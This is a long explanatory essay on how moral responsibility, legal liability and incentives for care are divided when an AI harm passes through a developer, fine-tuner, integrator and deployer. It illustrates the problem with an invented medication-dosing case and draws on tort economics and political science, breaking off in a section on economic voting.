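# Who is held responsible when an AI harm passes through several companies

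## The chain from model to harm, and what responsibility means in it

Most AI products pass through several companies before anyone uses them. A developer trains a general-purpose model, which can answer questions and write text on almost any subject. A fine-tuner trains that model further for a narrower purpose, such as medicine. An integrator builds the model into an application, and a deployer, which might be a hospital or a bank, uses the application with its staff or customers. The user is the person who gives the system instructions or acts on its output. One company can hold several of these roles, and real chains can be longer. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) also counts the suppliers of data and computing power and the services that host models.

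When such a product injures someone, several of these companies may have contributed to the injury. Somebody then has to work out who caused it, who deserves blame and who pays. This was easier with older AI systems that performed a single task. The maker and buyer often built such a system together, as Wang and colleagues point out, and both could foresee most of what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model may never hear of most of the products that other companies build with it.

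### The dosing case

An invented case shows how the roles relate. Company A, a large developer, trains a general model. Before release, its testers find that the model sometimes confuses units, such as pounds and kilograms. Company A discloses this in one passage of a long technical document and does nothing more about it. The fault rarely matters in medicine at this stage, because the model declines to answer questions about drug doses.

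Company B, a start-up, fine-tunes the model for medical work. Its customers want answers, and B's training removes the model's refusals. Company C then builds a dosing application on B's model. A nurse types in the drug and the patient's weight, and a dose appears on the screen. C could have had the software compare every dose with a standard prescribing table, but it didn't.

Clinic D buys the application. One of D's nurses enters a patient's weight in pounds, the model treats the number as kilograms, and the resulting dose is more than twice the right amount. The nurse gives the dose without checking it. The patient suffers a lasting injury and a loss of $1,000,000. D is liable for the nurse's mistake because the nurse is its employee, a rule called vicarious liability.

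| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed | What it could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer | That the model made unit errors; not that anyone would use it for dosing | Fix the fault, or warn its customers directly | The whole loss, easily |
| B, fine-tuner | That it had removed the refusals; it had not read the passage on unit errors | Keep the refusals, or test the model's doses before selling it | $50,000, with no insurance |
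| C, integrator | That nurses would act on the doses and that models make mistakes; nothing of A's tests | Add the check against the prescribing table | $300,000, from insurance |
| D, deployer | That its staff used the application on patients; it had a written rule that they verify doses | Enforce the rule, or buy a safer product | The whole loss, from insurance |
| D's nurse, user | The patient, the drug and the clinic's rule; nothing of the model's faults | Look up the dose | Very little |

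The patient could win a case against B and still collect almost nothing. Lawyers describe a party in B's position as judgment-proof.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find that knowledge, like money, is badly distributed along AI supply chains generally. Developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them. The companies that adapt models for the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable. Users understand their own work best but may not know about faults found further up the chain. Companies sometimes keep what they know confidential, and sometimes create a risk without noticing it.

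Companies can also create a risk together that none of them creates alone. A's unit errors did little damage in medicine while the model refused dosing questions, and B's removal of the refusals would have mattered much less if the model had handled units correctly. The danger came from a model that both made unit errors and answered dosing questions, and neither company examined that combination.

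### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Saying that C, or the nurse, "was responsible" can mean several things. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) separates these senses with a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Three of its four categories matter directly here: causing a harm, deserving moral blame for it, and being legally liable for it. The fourth, the duties attached to a role, is relevant when someone has failed in such a duty. Accountability, in the sense of having to explain oneself to someone who can impose a consequence, needs separate treatment.

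Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. A party has it if its conduct was *a* cause of the harm, even if other causes mattered more. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. Every party in the dosing case meets this test, because the patient would have been safe if A had fixed the unit error, B had kept the refusals, C had added the check, D had enforced its rule or the nurse had looked up the dose. So causation does not help much in choosing among them. NHS England advises people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because readers associate it with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues think investigators can keep the word if they remember that causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for blame.

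A party is morally to blame only if it could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe each other. The parties differ on these conditions. B removed a safeguard without finding out what it guarded against. C knew that nurses would act on its numbers and omitted an obvious check. A knew of the fault and did the minimum about it. The nurse broke a rule, but with far less information than any of the companies had. D's managers had made a sensible rule, and their worst failing was not making sure staff followed it.

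Yet D may be the party that pays. Vicarious liability does not depend on any fault by the employer, so an employer can be liable without being to blame at all. Negligence law can also separate liability from blame, though less obviously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts the leading case, in which a farmer's hayrick was at risk of catching fire. He tried to reduce the risk but made it worse, and the fire burned down a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities but held him liable because the standard was what a reasonable person would have done.

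Foreseeability, however, can protect companies near the top of the chain. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose earlier legal statements English judges have adopted, considered how English private law applies to harms from AI. It concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee, as Legal IT Insider reported in *AI liability clarified*. A could invoke that principle, but its own test results would make that harder to argue. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so the model itself cannot be liable.

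The standard definition of accountability comes from Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. An actor is accountable when it has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a professional body, that can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor need not be punished, but it must be possible for it to face consequences. Bovens adds that transparency alone does not amount to accountability. A therefore could not show that it was accountable just by publishing a long technical document, because nobody could question A about the document or make A do anything as a result.

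These four kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. All the parties helped to cause the injury. B and C probably deserve the most blame. D is the natural target for a lawsuit because it has the insurance and a name that the patient knows. The nurse, whose profession has disciplinary tribunals, may be the only one who ever has to explain to a panel what happened.

Porter and colleagues regard that last outcome as a known hazard. Writers on medical AI use the term "liability sink" for a clinician who absorbs the legal liability for a faulty system. A related term, "moral crumple zone", describes the nearest person taking the blame for a failure that began elsewhere, as the front of a car takes the impact of a crash.

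### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for the results to any of them. He named this the problem of many hands, and writers on AI now apply the phrase to chains of companies.

Thompson rejected the two usual solutions. One is to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy. This is disproportionate, because a minister who takes all the blame for a clerk's error suffers for something the minister barely influenced. This solution is hardly available in a chain of companies, because no company is at the top. Nobody at A can give orders to C, and Reed and colleagues observe that no single entity controls an entire AI supply chain.

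The other usual solution is to blame the group as a whole, which ignores differences that matter. Bovens illustrates this with a fraud at the EU's statistical office. The director who ordered secret accounts and a statistician who was only processing data belonged to the same organisation, but they hardly deserve the same blame. Courts often treat each organisation as a single actor, so they don't have to find out which employee did what. In the dosing case, this reduces the many engineers, managers and clinicians to four defendants, but it doesn't settle how to choose among the four.

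Thompson's answer was to judge each contributor separately and to be strict about excuses. A person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) works through the excuses that people in organisations offer, which apply easily to companies too.

B might argue that if it had not removed the refusals, some other start-up would have. Thompson replies that anyone else who removed them could say the same, and if the excuse works for everyone, no one is responsible. C might plead that it had never heard of the unit errors. But ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and C should have expected mistakes of this general kind. The nurse might say that a crowded ward left no time to look anything up. Thompson would give this some weight, because pressure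 narrows the alternatives a person really had. A fair judgement has to state what those alternatives were, but some responsibility normally remains.

Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short "in principle" when people act together. They attribute this conclusion mainly to faulty method. The dosing case partly supports them, since it is not hard to say what each party did wrong. But Thompson points out that even after every individual has received a fair share of blame, the harm can still look far larger than all their faults together. The patient's injury is out of proportion to the missing check and the unread passage, which are ordinary lapses. Thompson proposes appointing particular people in advance to oversee how the whole arrangement works, so that there is someone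 to blame if they neglect it. In the dosing case, nobody had the job of asking whether B's changes were safe given A's known faults.

Fine-tuning adds a difficulty that did not arise with Thompson's officials, because it changes the component itself. An investigator can take the brakes out of a crashed car and test them. Product law in the United States relies on this kind of separation. In general, a component's supplier is liable only if the component was itself defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in that work. Wang and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model cannot be separated in this way. B's training changed A's model, and after the injury it may be hard to tell whether the unit error was an original fault in A's model or one that B's training had made worse. Courts can still investigate, but it will take longer and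 cost more.

### The vocabulary of liability

The patient's claim depends first on what the law requires them to prove. *Negligence* is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the duty covered. *Strict liability* applies even if the defendant took reasonable care. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes it as a duty not to injure "full stop", and gives blasting with dynamite as an example.

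When several defendants are liable, the law also needs a rule for dividing the loss. Under *proportionate liability*, also called several liability, each owes the patient only its own share, so the patient loses whatever B cannot pay. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient may collect the whole $1,000,000 from any one of them. If B cannot pay, the other defendants bear its share.

A defendant that has paid more than its share may then have a right of *contribution*, which lets it recover the others' shares from them. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) reports that courts usually set those shares either equally or by comparing the defendants' fault. An *indemnity* is a promise, usually in a contract, to cover another party's liability. For instance, C might have promised D to pay for any claim arising from the application. According to the trade magazine CLM, contribution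 divides a loss by fault, while indemnity moves the entire loss from one wrongdoer to another.

Open Casebook's notes on the *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* warn that "joint" and "several" have different and sometimes contradictory meanings from one jurisdiction to the next.

### Blame that people share and blame that disappears

Several parties can share the blame for one injury. The nurse's mistake does not make C's omission any less serious. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, makes the related point that one person can be more responsible than another without the difference translating into shares of compensation. Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total, because the patient lost $1,000,000 and should receive it once, but courts have long divided such sums. Wang and colleagues describe how, in product liability, everyone in the chain of commerce can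 be liable to the injured person, and the court leaves those parties to sort out who ultimately pays. Wang and colleagues see no inherent problem in dividing up the roles, provided that someone is liable in the end.

The failure comes when each party uses another's fault to excuse its own. A can say its model refused dosing questions until B interfered. B can say the model already confused units when it arrived. C can say it bought a medical model and expected it to be fit for medicine, and the nurse can say the same of C's application. All of these statements are true, but if each counts as a complete excuse, nobody is to blame for an injury that any of them could have prevented.

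Some parties can also escape blame while others take it. Suppose the nurse loses their job over the wrong dose and D's insurer pays the patient in full. Even then, A's warning is still deep in a technical document, and C is still selling the application without the check.

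## Theory: why shared responsibility weakens care, and which liability rules restore it

Philosophers and economists have both tried to explain why responsibility weakens when many parties share it. Philosophers mostly ask whether anyone still deserves blame, while economists ask whether anyone still has enough reason to be careful.

### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable in a society that relies on computers: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, apply the same four to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

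Thompson's problem of many hands also arises in software. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate parts, and the finished program depends on other companies' programs and hardware. Machine learning adds another layer, because many people have already worked on a pre-trained model before another company builds on it. Even so, Cooper and colleagues think tracing a harm back through the layers is a technical challenge that people can meet. That seems right for the dosing case. Someone with A's test results, B's training records and C's design documents could reconstruct most of what went wrong, though all three companies would have to hand them over.

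The barrier of "bugs" is the habit of treating software errors as a natural hazard that nobody could have avoided and nobody is at fault for. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning than it was for older software. A system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy will misjudge some patients, and its developer can call every one of those mistakes expected. But the excuse gets weaker further down a chain. If models inevitably make errors, A may have an excuse for not removing them all, but C has a stronger reason to check every dose.

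People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet can cause a death but has no intentions. A chain of companies makes it easier to blame the computer because the model does not wholly belong to any of them. A trained it, B altered it, and the staff at D see only C's screen.

Ownership without liability describes software companies that keep the rights to their products but use their terms of service to refuse responsibility for them. In a chain, each company can include such terms in its contract with the next, but the patient hasn't agreed to any of them.

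### The responsibility gap

All four barriers let people escape blame they deserve. Matthias (2004) went further in *The responsibility gap*, arguing that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who deserves the blame.

Matthias's argument starts from the premise that responsibility requires control. With an ordinary machine, who had control depends on the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. An operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for whatever it does within that description, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does anything else. For example, someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

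A learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so no manual can describe what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a large financial loss. The operator gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had adjusted its own parameters, and a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

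Some of this fits the dosing case badly, because B's model did not keep learning on the ward. It behaved as B's training had left it, and B could have tested it before selling it. The point about manuals fits much better. A's technical document did not say what the model would do when a nurse asked for a dose, and no document could cover every product that A's customers might build. So A never handed over control as a candle maker does, but it did not control what B and C made either.

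The usual reply to Matthias is that someone always chose to build, sell or deploy the machine, and can answer for that choice even if they could not have predicted the particular error. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without properly advertising its dangers. But he treats that as a separate matter, and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. The reply is most convincing when the person who chose knew what kind of error to expect, as C did. Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, although D's vicarious liability shows that a party can have one without the other.

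In a chain of companies, however, the reply produces too many candidates. A chose to release the model, B to remove the refusals, C to leave out the check and D to buy the result, but none of them chose the combination that injured the patient. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that responsibility belongs to the whole association of people behind an action, including those whose judgement the model carries. It criticises liability rules that follow the chain from provider to deployer but leave those people out. That may be a fair account of who took part, but it does not help a court divide the patient's loss. There are also economic reasons to think that sharing a loss among more people can make each of them less careful.

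### Why a divided loss buys too little care

Economists who study accident law usually ask which liability rules lead to sensible precautions, rather than who is to blame. They assume that each party compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it would save.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a party spends *x* on care, and an accident that does damage *L* then happens with probability *p*(*x*). The best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, so the party should take every precaution that reduces expected harm by more than it costs. A party that must pay for the whole loss will do this out of self-interest.

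A party that pays only half the loss will minimise *x* + ½*p*(*x*)*L* instead. It will skip any precaution that prevents less than two dollars of harm per dollar spent. If four companies share the loss equally, each will skip any precaution that prevents less than four dollars' worth.

For example, a developer and a deployer might sell a product that causes expected harm of 100 a year. The harm consists of many small injuries, so the total is fairly predictable. Each company can reduce the harm by 30 if it spends 20 on care.

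| Who takes care | Harm | Spending on care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One of them | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 80 |

If a developer and a deployer can each reduce the harm by 30 by spending 20 on care, both should do so. But if the law makes them split the harm equally, neither will. A developer that spends 20 saves itself only 15, because the other 15 goes to the deployer. The deployer faces the same calculation. Neither company's calculation depends on what the other does, so even a developer that fully trusts the deployer to be careful will not be careful itself.

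Unequal shares don't solve the problem. If the developer bears 80% of the harm, it saves 24 by spending 20, so it takes care. But the deployer would save only 6, so it does not. Each company takes care only if it bears more than two thirds of the harm, and two companies cannot both bear that much.

### Holmström's result

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved a general version of this for a team that shares what it produces. Each member chooses how hard to work and alone bears the burden of that effort. More effort by any member raises the team's output, with diminishing returns. Nobody can observe anyone else's effort, so pay can depend only on the total output. Members value each extra dollar equally, so they do not mind risk. Their shares always add up to exactly what the team produced, which economists call budget balance. Under these assumptions, no way of dividing the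 output leads every member to put in the effort that would be best for the team as a whole.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of notes on the theorem, gives a short argument for when pay varies smoothly with output. At the best level of effort, a little more work by a member would cost that member exactly as much as it adds to the team's output. Members will choose that level only if they receive everything they add, so each member's pay would have to rise by a dollar whenever output rises by a dollar. But if the shares add up to the output, total pay can rise by only a dollar, so a team of two or more cannot give every member the full dollar.

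A more complex rule with sudden penalties does not solve the problem if the companies together pay exactly the harm. Suppose the harm would have been 40 if the developer and the deployer had both been careful, but it is 70 because one of them was careless, and nobody can tell which. Each company saves 20 by being careless, so the rule must raise each company's bill by at least 20 to deter both. The bills would then rise by at least 40 in total, but the harm rose by only 30, so the companies would have to pay more than the harm.

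One of two ways out is to abandon budget balance, so that the companies together pay more than the amount of the harm. In the original setting, Border gives the example of a contract that pays all the members well if output reaches the best level and pays them nothing if it falls short. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that after a failure the members would all rather cancel the contract and share what they have produced. To prevent this, they need to promise that output to an outsider, who then has an interest in their failing.

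Rasmusen also shows that the theorem depends on its assumption about risk. If the members dislike risk enough, or have enough to lose, a contract that punishes members at random can produce the best effort while the shares still add up. One version punishes a single "scapegoat", and another, the "massacre", punishes everyone but one. But Rasmusen acknowledges that people may find random punishment morally distressing, and a court could hardly choose a defendant at random.

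The other way out is to observe how careful each party was. Negligence law attempts this.

### Rules that restore care

Suppose a careless company bears the whole loss when the other was careful, and two careless companies split it. The table gives the developer's total cost, including what it spends on care. The deployer's is the same with the roles reversed.

| Rule | Deployer careful: developer careful / careless | Deployer careless: developer careful / careless |
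|---|---|---|
| The two always split the harm equally | 40 / **35** | 55 / **50** |
| A careless company pays alone; two careless companies split; careful companies pay nothing | **20** / 70 | **20** / 50 |
| The same, but two careful companies split the remaining harm | **40** / 70 | **20** / 50 |

The developer will choose the cheaper option in each pair, shown in bold. Being careless is always cheaper under an equal split, while being careful is always cheaper under the negligence rule in the second row. Under that rule both companies take care, and the total cost falls to 80. But the victim bears the remaining 40, because neither company was negligent.

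The rule in the last row holds the companies strictly liable to the victim and divides that liability between them according to fault. It leads to the same care and compensates the victim in full. However, careful companies pay more under it than under negligence, which might discourage some from offering the product.

Kornhauser and Revesz reach a similar conclusion for two firms that dump waste at the same site. If both firms can pay, and courts set the standard of care at the right level, negligence with joint and several liability leads both to meet the standard. They cannot both do better by being careless, because together they would pay for all the extra damage, which is more than they would gain.

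Proportionate liability does worse in their model, where a careless firm pays only for its share of the extra damage, based on how much waste it dumped, and the victim cannot recover the rest from a firm that was not negligent. In the numerical example, a careless deployer that paid for half of the extra 30 in damage would save 20 and pay 15. But this result depends on how courts define a share. If a court divided liability purely by fault, the one careless company would bear all of it, so the deployer would take care.

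All these rules depend on courts being able to tell who was careless. Fine-tuning makes this difficult because B's training may have changed the fault that a court would need to attribute to A. If the court can't tell and divides the loss in fixed shares, the top row of the table applies again.

The example also assumes that each company's precaution adds to the other's. In the dosing case, one precaution by any of the parties would have been enough. Legal economists call this alternative care, and dividing the loss can discourage precaution here too. In *Tortfest*, Dillbary (2013) gives the example of a $100 injury in a restaurant that either the gas supplier could prevent with a $60 detector or the restaurant's owner could prevent with a $70 fire extinguisher. If each expects to pay $50 for the injury, neither buys anything. Dillbary traces one solution to *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*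 (Landes and Posner, 1980). A court can find both parties liable and then use indemnity to shift the whole loss to the gas supplier, which could have prevented the injury more cheaply.

In the dosing case that party is probably C, which only had to compare each dose with a standard table. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of AI agents that act on a person's behalf, endorses a similar principle, that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. It presents this as a useful guide because its model does not single out one liability rule. The principle has drawbacks. A court has to work out which precaution was cheapest, and if it puts the whole loss on C, A and B pay nothing although both were at fault.

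### Companies that cannot pay

A liability rule has little effect on a company with no assets to lose. Shavell observes that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such a party may take too little care, and may also enter a dangerous business it would have avoided if it had to pay for all the harm.

Suppose the deployer in the example has assets of only 15 and the negligence rule applies. Being careful costs it 20 and being careless costs it at most 15, so it stops taking care. (Shavell counts care as effort with a monetary value, so even a poor company can supply it.) If the developer is still careful, the harm rises from 40 to 70, of which the deployer pays 15 and the victim bears 55.

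Negligence reduces this problem more than strict liability does. Under negligence, a careful party owes nothing, so the deployer will take care as long as it has more than 20 to lose. If the deployer is instead strictly liable for all the harm, care only reduces its liability from 70 to 40, and it needs assets of more than 60 to save more than the 20 that care costs. Shavell proves that, in general, parties begin to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability.

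Poor companies have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that these requirements can improve both care and decisions about whether to enter a business, but may keep out small companies whose products would be worth having. Compulsory insurance works best if the insurer can see how careful its customer is, because otherwise the customer has even less reason to take care than it would without insurance.

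An insurer could fairly easily check whether C's software compares doses with a prescribing table, but it would have more trouble judging whether B had tested its model thoroughly. The insurer's ability to check matters most for B, the judgment-proof company in the chain.

One company's inability to pay can also affect how careful another company is. Joint and several liability makes a solvent company cover an insolvent one's share, which usually gives the solvent company more reason to be careful. But Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect, in which the extra burden is so large that the solvent company also begins to act as though it had nothing to lose.

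The example shows this if care costs the developer 10 instead of 20, the developer has assets of 75, and the deployer has no assets and takes no care. Under strict proportionate liability, the developer owes half the harm. Care reduces that from 50 to 35, which saves more than it costs, so the developer takes care. Under joint and several liability, the developer owes all the harm, which is 100 if it is careless and 70 if it is careful. It can pay only 75 of the 100, so care saves it only 5 and it takes no care. A developer with ample assets would save the full 30 and take care. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that when solvency is limited, neither rule is always better. The domino effect is therefore a more serious objection in chains of small companies than in chains headed by a large developer such as A.

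### When bargaining makes the legal split irrelevant

In the analysis so far, the companies act separately, but companies in a supply chain already have contracts with each other. According to an argument associated with the economist Ronald Coase, companies that can bargain easily will agree to take the right precautions however the law divides the loss between them.

In the example, two careless companies pay 50 each under an equal split. If both promise by contract to take care, each spends 20 on care and pays 20 in damages, for a total of 40, which is 10 less than before. If the law had put the whole loss on the developer, the developer could pay the deployer to be careful and still come out ahead. The legal split affects how much money each company ends up with, but not how careful it is.

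For this to happen, the companies together must bear the whole loss, and each must be able to check that the other keeps its promise. If neither can verify the other's care, they can only agree on a different way to divide the harm, and Holmström's theorem shows that no such division solves the problem.

The companies also need to know which risks they are bargaining over. A and B could not have priced the danger that injured the patient, because neither had noticed it. They might have agreed in general terms that B would test for errors in medical use. That promise would have been useful, but they could still have disputed whether B kept it.

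Companies can sometimes strike a bargain even when one of them cannot pay all the damages it owes. Suppose again that the deployer has assets of 15, but that liability is strict and the developer must pay whatever the deployer cannot. If only the developer is careful, the harm is 70 and the developer pays 55 of it. If both are careful, the harm is 40 and the developer pays 25. Paying the deployer 20 to be careful would save the developer 30 in damages and leave it 10 better off, so it has a reason to supervise a customer that the law alone could not deter.

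Under the negligence rule the developer has no such reason, because a careful developer owes nothing whatever the deployer does. The gain from the deployer's care would go to the victim, whose loss would fall from 55 to 40. Care costs the deployer 20 and saves it 15 in damages, so a payment of a little more than 5 would persuade it to take care. Both would benefit if the victim paid that amount, but a patient doesn't negotiate with a clinic's managers about software checks before being given a drug. Bargaining can make the division of liability between the companies irrelevant, as Coase argued, but it doesn't do this for the division between the companies and people outside their contracts.

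### Formal models of AI supply chains

A few recent models apply this kind of reasoning to AI. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) studies a "generalist" that makes a model and a "specialist" that adapts it. The two first agree how to divide the revenue. The generalist then invests in the model's performance, and the specialist decides how much to improve it further. In one illustration, the generalist's agreed share is 80%. The generalist brings performance to 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. The generalist then receives 20 in revenue and the specialist receives 5.

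Laufer and colleagues find that potential specialists fall into three groups. Contributors improve the model before they sell it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers do not use it. A specialist can negotiate a share even if its costs are very different from the generalist's, because it can threaten to refuse the deal.

The analysis covers performance and revenue but not accidents or liability, so it doesn't show which liability rule is best. It does describe a familiar incentive problem. A specialist that keeps 20% of the revenue will stop improving the model once another dollar of revenue costs it more than 20 cents to generate. If safety brings in revenue the way performance does, the specialist will underinvest in safety too. If customers can't see how safe a product is, the specialist may not invest in safety at all.

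*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models safety explicitly. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then make their own safety investments and, finally, compete for customers. More safety training makes accidents less frequent, with diminishing returns. The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm but is better suited to its product. In the main version of the model, only the firms suffer losses from accidents, through damaged reputation or regulatory penalties.

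The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Part of its gain is therefore their loss. The provider may invest too little for either the industry's profit or the market's wider welfare, because its work benefits all the firms but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates.

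Tsoy then finds that minimum safety levels, whether for the provider or for the firms, raise investment in the AI model. Strict ones also reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Laufer and colleagues (2025) had earlier found, using a model with one provider and one firm, that weak safety rules can reduce investment. Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. Whether weak rules reduce investment therefore seems to depend on modelling choices that nobody has yet checked against real AI markets.

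In an extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents and finds that the outcome is similar. This is consistent with Coase's argument, since a provider that faces new liability can ask for a higher fee. But the provider and firms in the model know the risks and can pay, and Tsoy considers only fairly minor errors, not catastrophic ones. In the dosing case, B could not pay, and nobody had worked out the risk. The model gives some reason to expect that competition would make companies like C careful about mistakes their customers notice, but much less reason to expect the same care about a rare injury to someone who never chose the product.

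### When weaker incentives do good

Sharing responsibility weakens bad incentives as well as good ones. In Dillbary's example, diluted liability prevents waste. Several campers might each start a fire that would burn down a $90 cabin, and each can prevent their own fire for $40. One or two campers should take care, since they would spend at most $80, but three should not, since they would spend $120 to protect a $90 cabin. If three campers share liability equally, each expects to pay $30 and rightly decides against the $40 precaution. Similarly, if one check would catch every wrong dose, there would be little point in A, B, C and D all paying for separate checks.

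Sharing responsibility can also reduce a bad incentive. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making*, a paper in *Constitutional Political Economy*, models politicians who each have some private evidence about which policy would work best, discuss it behind closed doors, and then choose a policy together. Each politician answers to different voters, and under certain conditions gains by misrepresenting the evidence so that colleagues will adopt a popular but bad policy. This temptation weakens as the group grows, because each politician has a smaller share of the responsibility for the policy and so gains less at the polls from pandering. A larger group also has more evidence to draw on.

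B faced a similar temptation, because its customers wanted a model that answered dosing questions. If A, B, C and D had decided together whether to remove the refusals and had shared the extra revenue, B would have had less to gain from pleasing those customers, and someone from A might have mentioned the unit errors. But companies in a supply chain seldom make decisions this way. B decided alone and kept the revenue from the sales that followed, while most of the cost of an injury would fall on others.

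## Elections: do voters punish less when power is shared?

The liability rules that economists recommend depend on a court that can work out who was careless. Voters also have to decide which parties were responsible for a bad outcome, but they can't divide the blame into shares because they can only vote for or against a party. If several parties govern together and voters can't tell who did what, they might punish all of them less. Political scientists have tested this idea for more than thirty years, mostly by looking at how governments fare at elections after the economy does badly.

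### Economic voting

Economic voting is the tendency to support the governing party when the economy is doing well and oppose it when the economy is doing badly. The pattern is strong in the United States. Hibbs's *Voting and the Macroeconomy* reports a model of presidential elections from 1952 to 1996 that uses only the growth in real incomes and the number of Americans killed fighting in Korea or Vietnam during each presidential term. Each extra percentage point of income growth, sustained over the term, added about 4 percentage points to the vote share of the president's party. Outside the war elections of 1952 and 1968, income growth explained around 90% of the variation in results.

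Studies that pooled elections from many democracies had found no such regular pattern. The economy's effect on votes was weak and changed from one analysis to the next, possibly because voters in some countries don't care much about the economy, or because they care just as much but don't know whom to hold responsible for it.

### Powell and Whitten's hypothesis

Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, argued for the second explanation. They hypothesized that the economy affects votes more when there is "clarity of responsibility", meaning that voters can easily tell which politicians are responsible for the economy. People who have lost their jobs know whom to vote against when one party controls the government and parliament, but if four parties govern together and need the opposition's help to pass laws, each can blame the others.

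Powell and Whitten analysed 102 elections held in 19 industrialised democracies between 1969 and 1988. They scored each country on five political features, listed in *Divided We Fall* (Maeda, 2009).

| Feature | Responsibility is clearer if | Responsibility is less clear if |
|---|---|---|
| Party cohesion | Members of a party vote together | Members often vote against their own party |
| Committee system | The governing side chairs the committees of parliament | Opposition parties chair some of them |
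| Bicameral opposition | The opposition is weak in the second chamber, or there isn't one | The opposition is strong there and can obstruct the government |
| Minority government | Governments usually have a majority | Governments often lack one |
| Coalition government | One party usually governs alone | Several parties often govern together |

Powell and Whitten added up the scores and sorted the countries into two groups. Maeda uses their classification for 17 parliamentary democracies. Australia, Austria, Canada, France, Greece, Ireland, Japan, New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom have high clarity. Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway have low clarity.

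Powell and Whitten found that voters held governing parties responsible for the economy in the high-clarity group but not in the low-clarity group. Maeda found the same contrast in 145 elections between 1965 and 1997. In the high-clarity countries, each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered the government's vote share by about half a percentage point when it faced two opposition parties of equal size. So a government with 10% unemployment at election time could expect a vote share about 2 points lower than one with 6%. In the low-clarity countries, Maeda could not detect any effect of unemployment.

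Two points can decide a close election, but they are a mild punishment for so many lost jobs. The contrast is also less certain than it looks. There may have been an effect in the seven countries where none was detected, because a wide margin of error can obscure a real effect. And even when an effect is statistically significant in one group but not in the other, the difference between the groups, which the hypothesis is about, may not be significant.

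### Confused voters or fair ones

Even if the difference is real, the reason may be that voters correctly judged that their government had little control over what happened, rather than that shared power confused them.

Hibbs sets out a version of this argument that the political scientist Gerald Kramer published in 1983, ten years before Powell and Whitten's article. Suppose voters respond only to the part of unemployment that the government could influence. A researcher sees total unemployment and cannot separate that part from the rest. Call the variance of the part that the government could influence *G*, and the variance of the part beyond its reach *E*. If the true penalty for each point of unemployment that the government could have influenced is *b*, the penalty that the researcher measures will be roughly

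*b* × *G* / (*G* + *E*).

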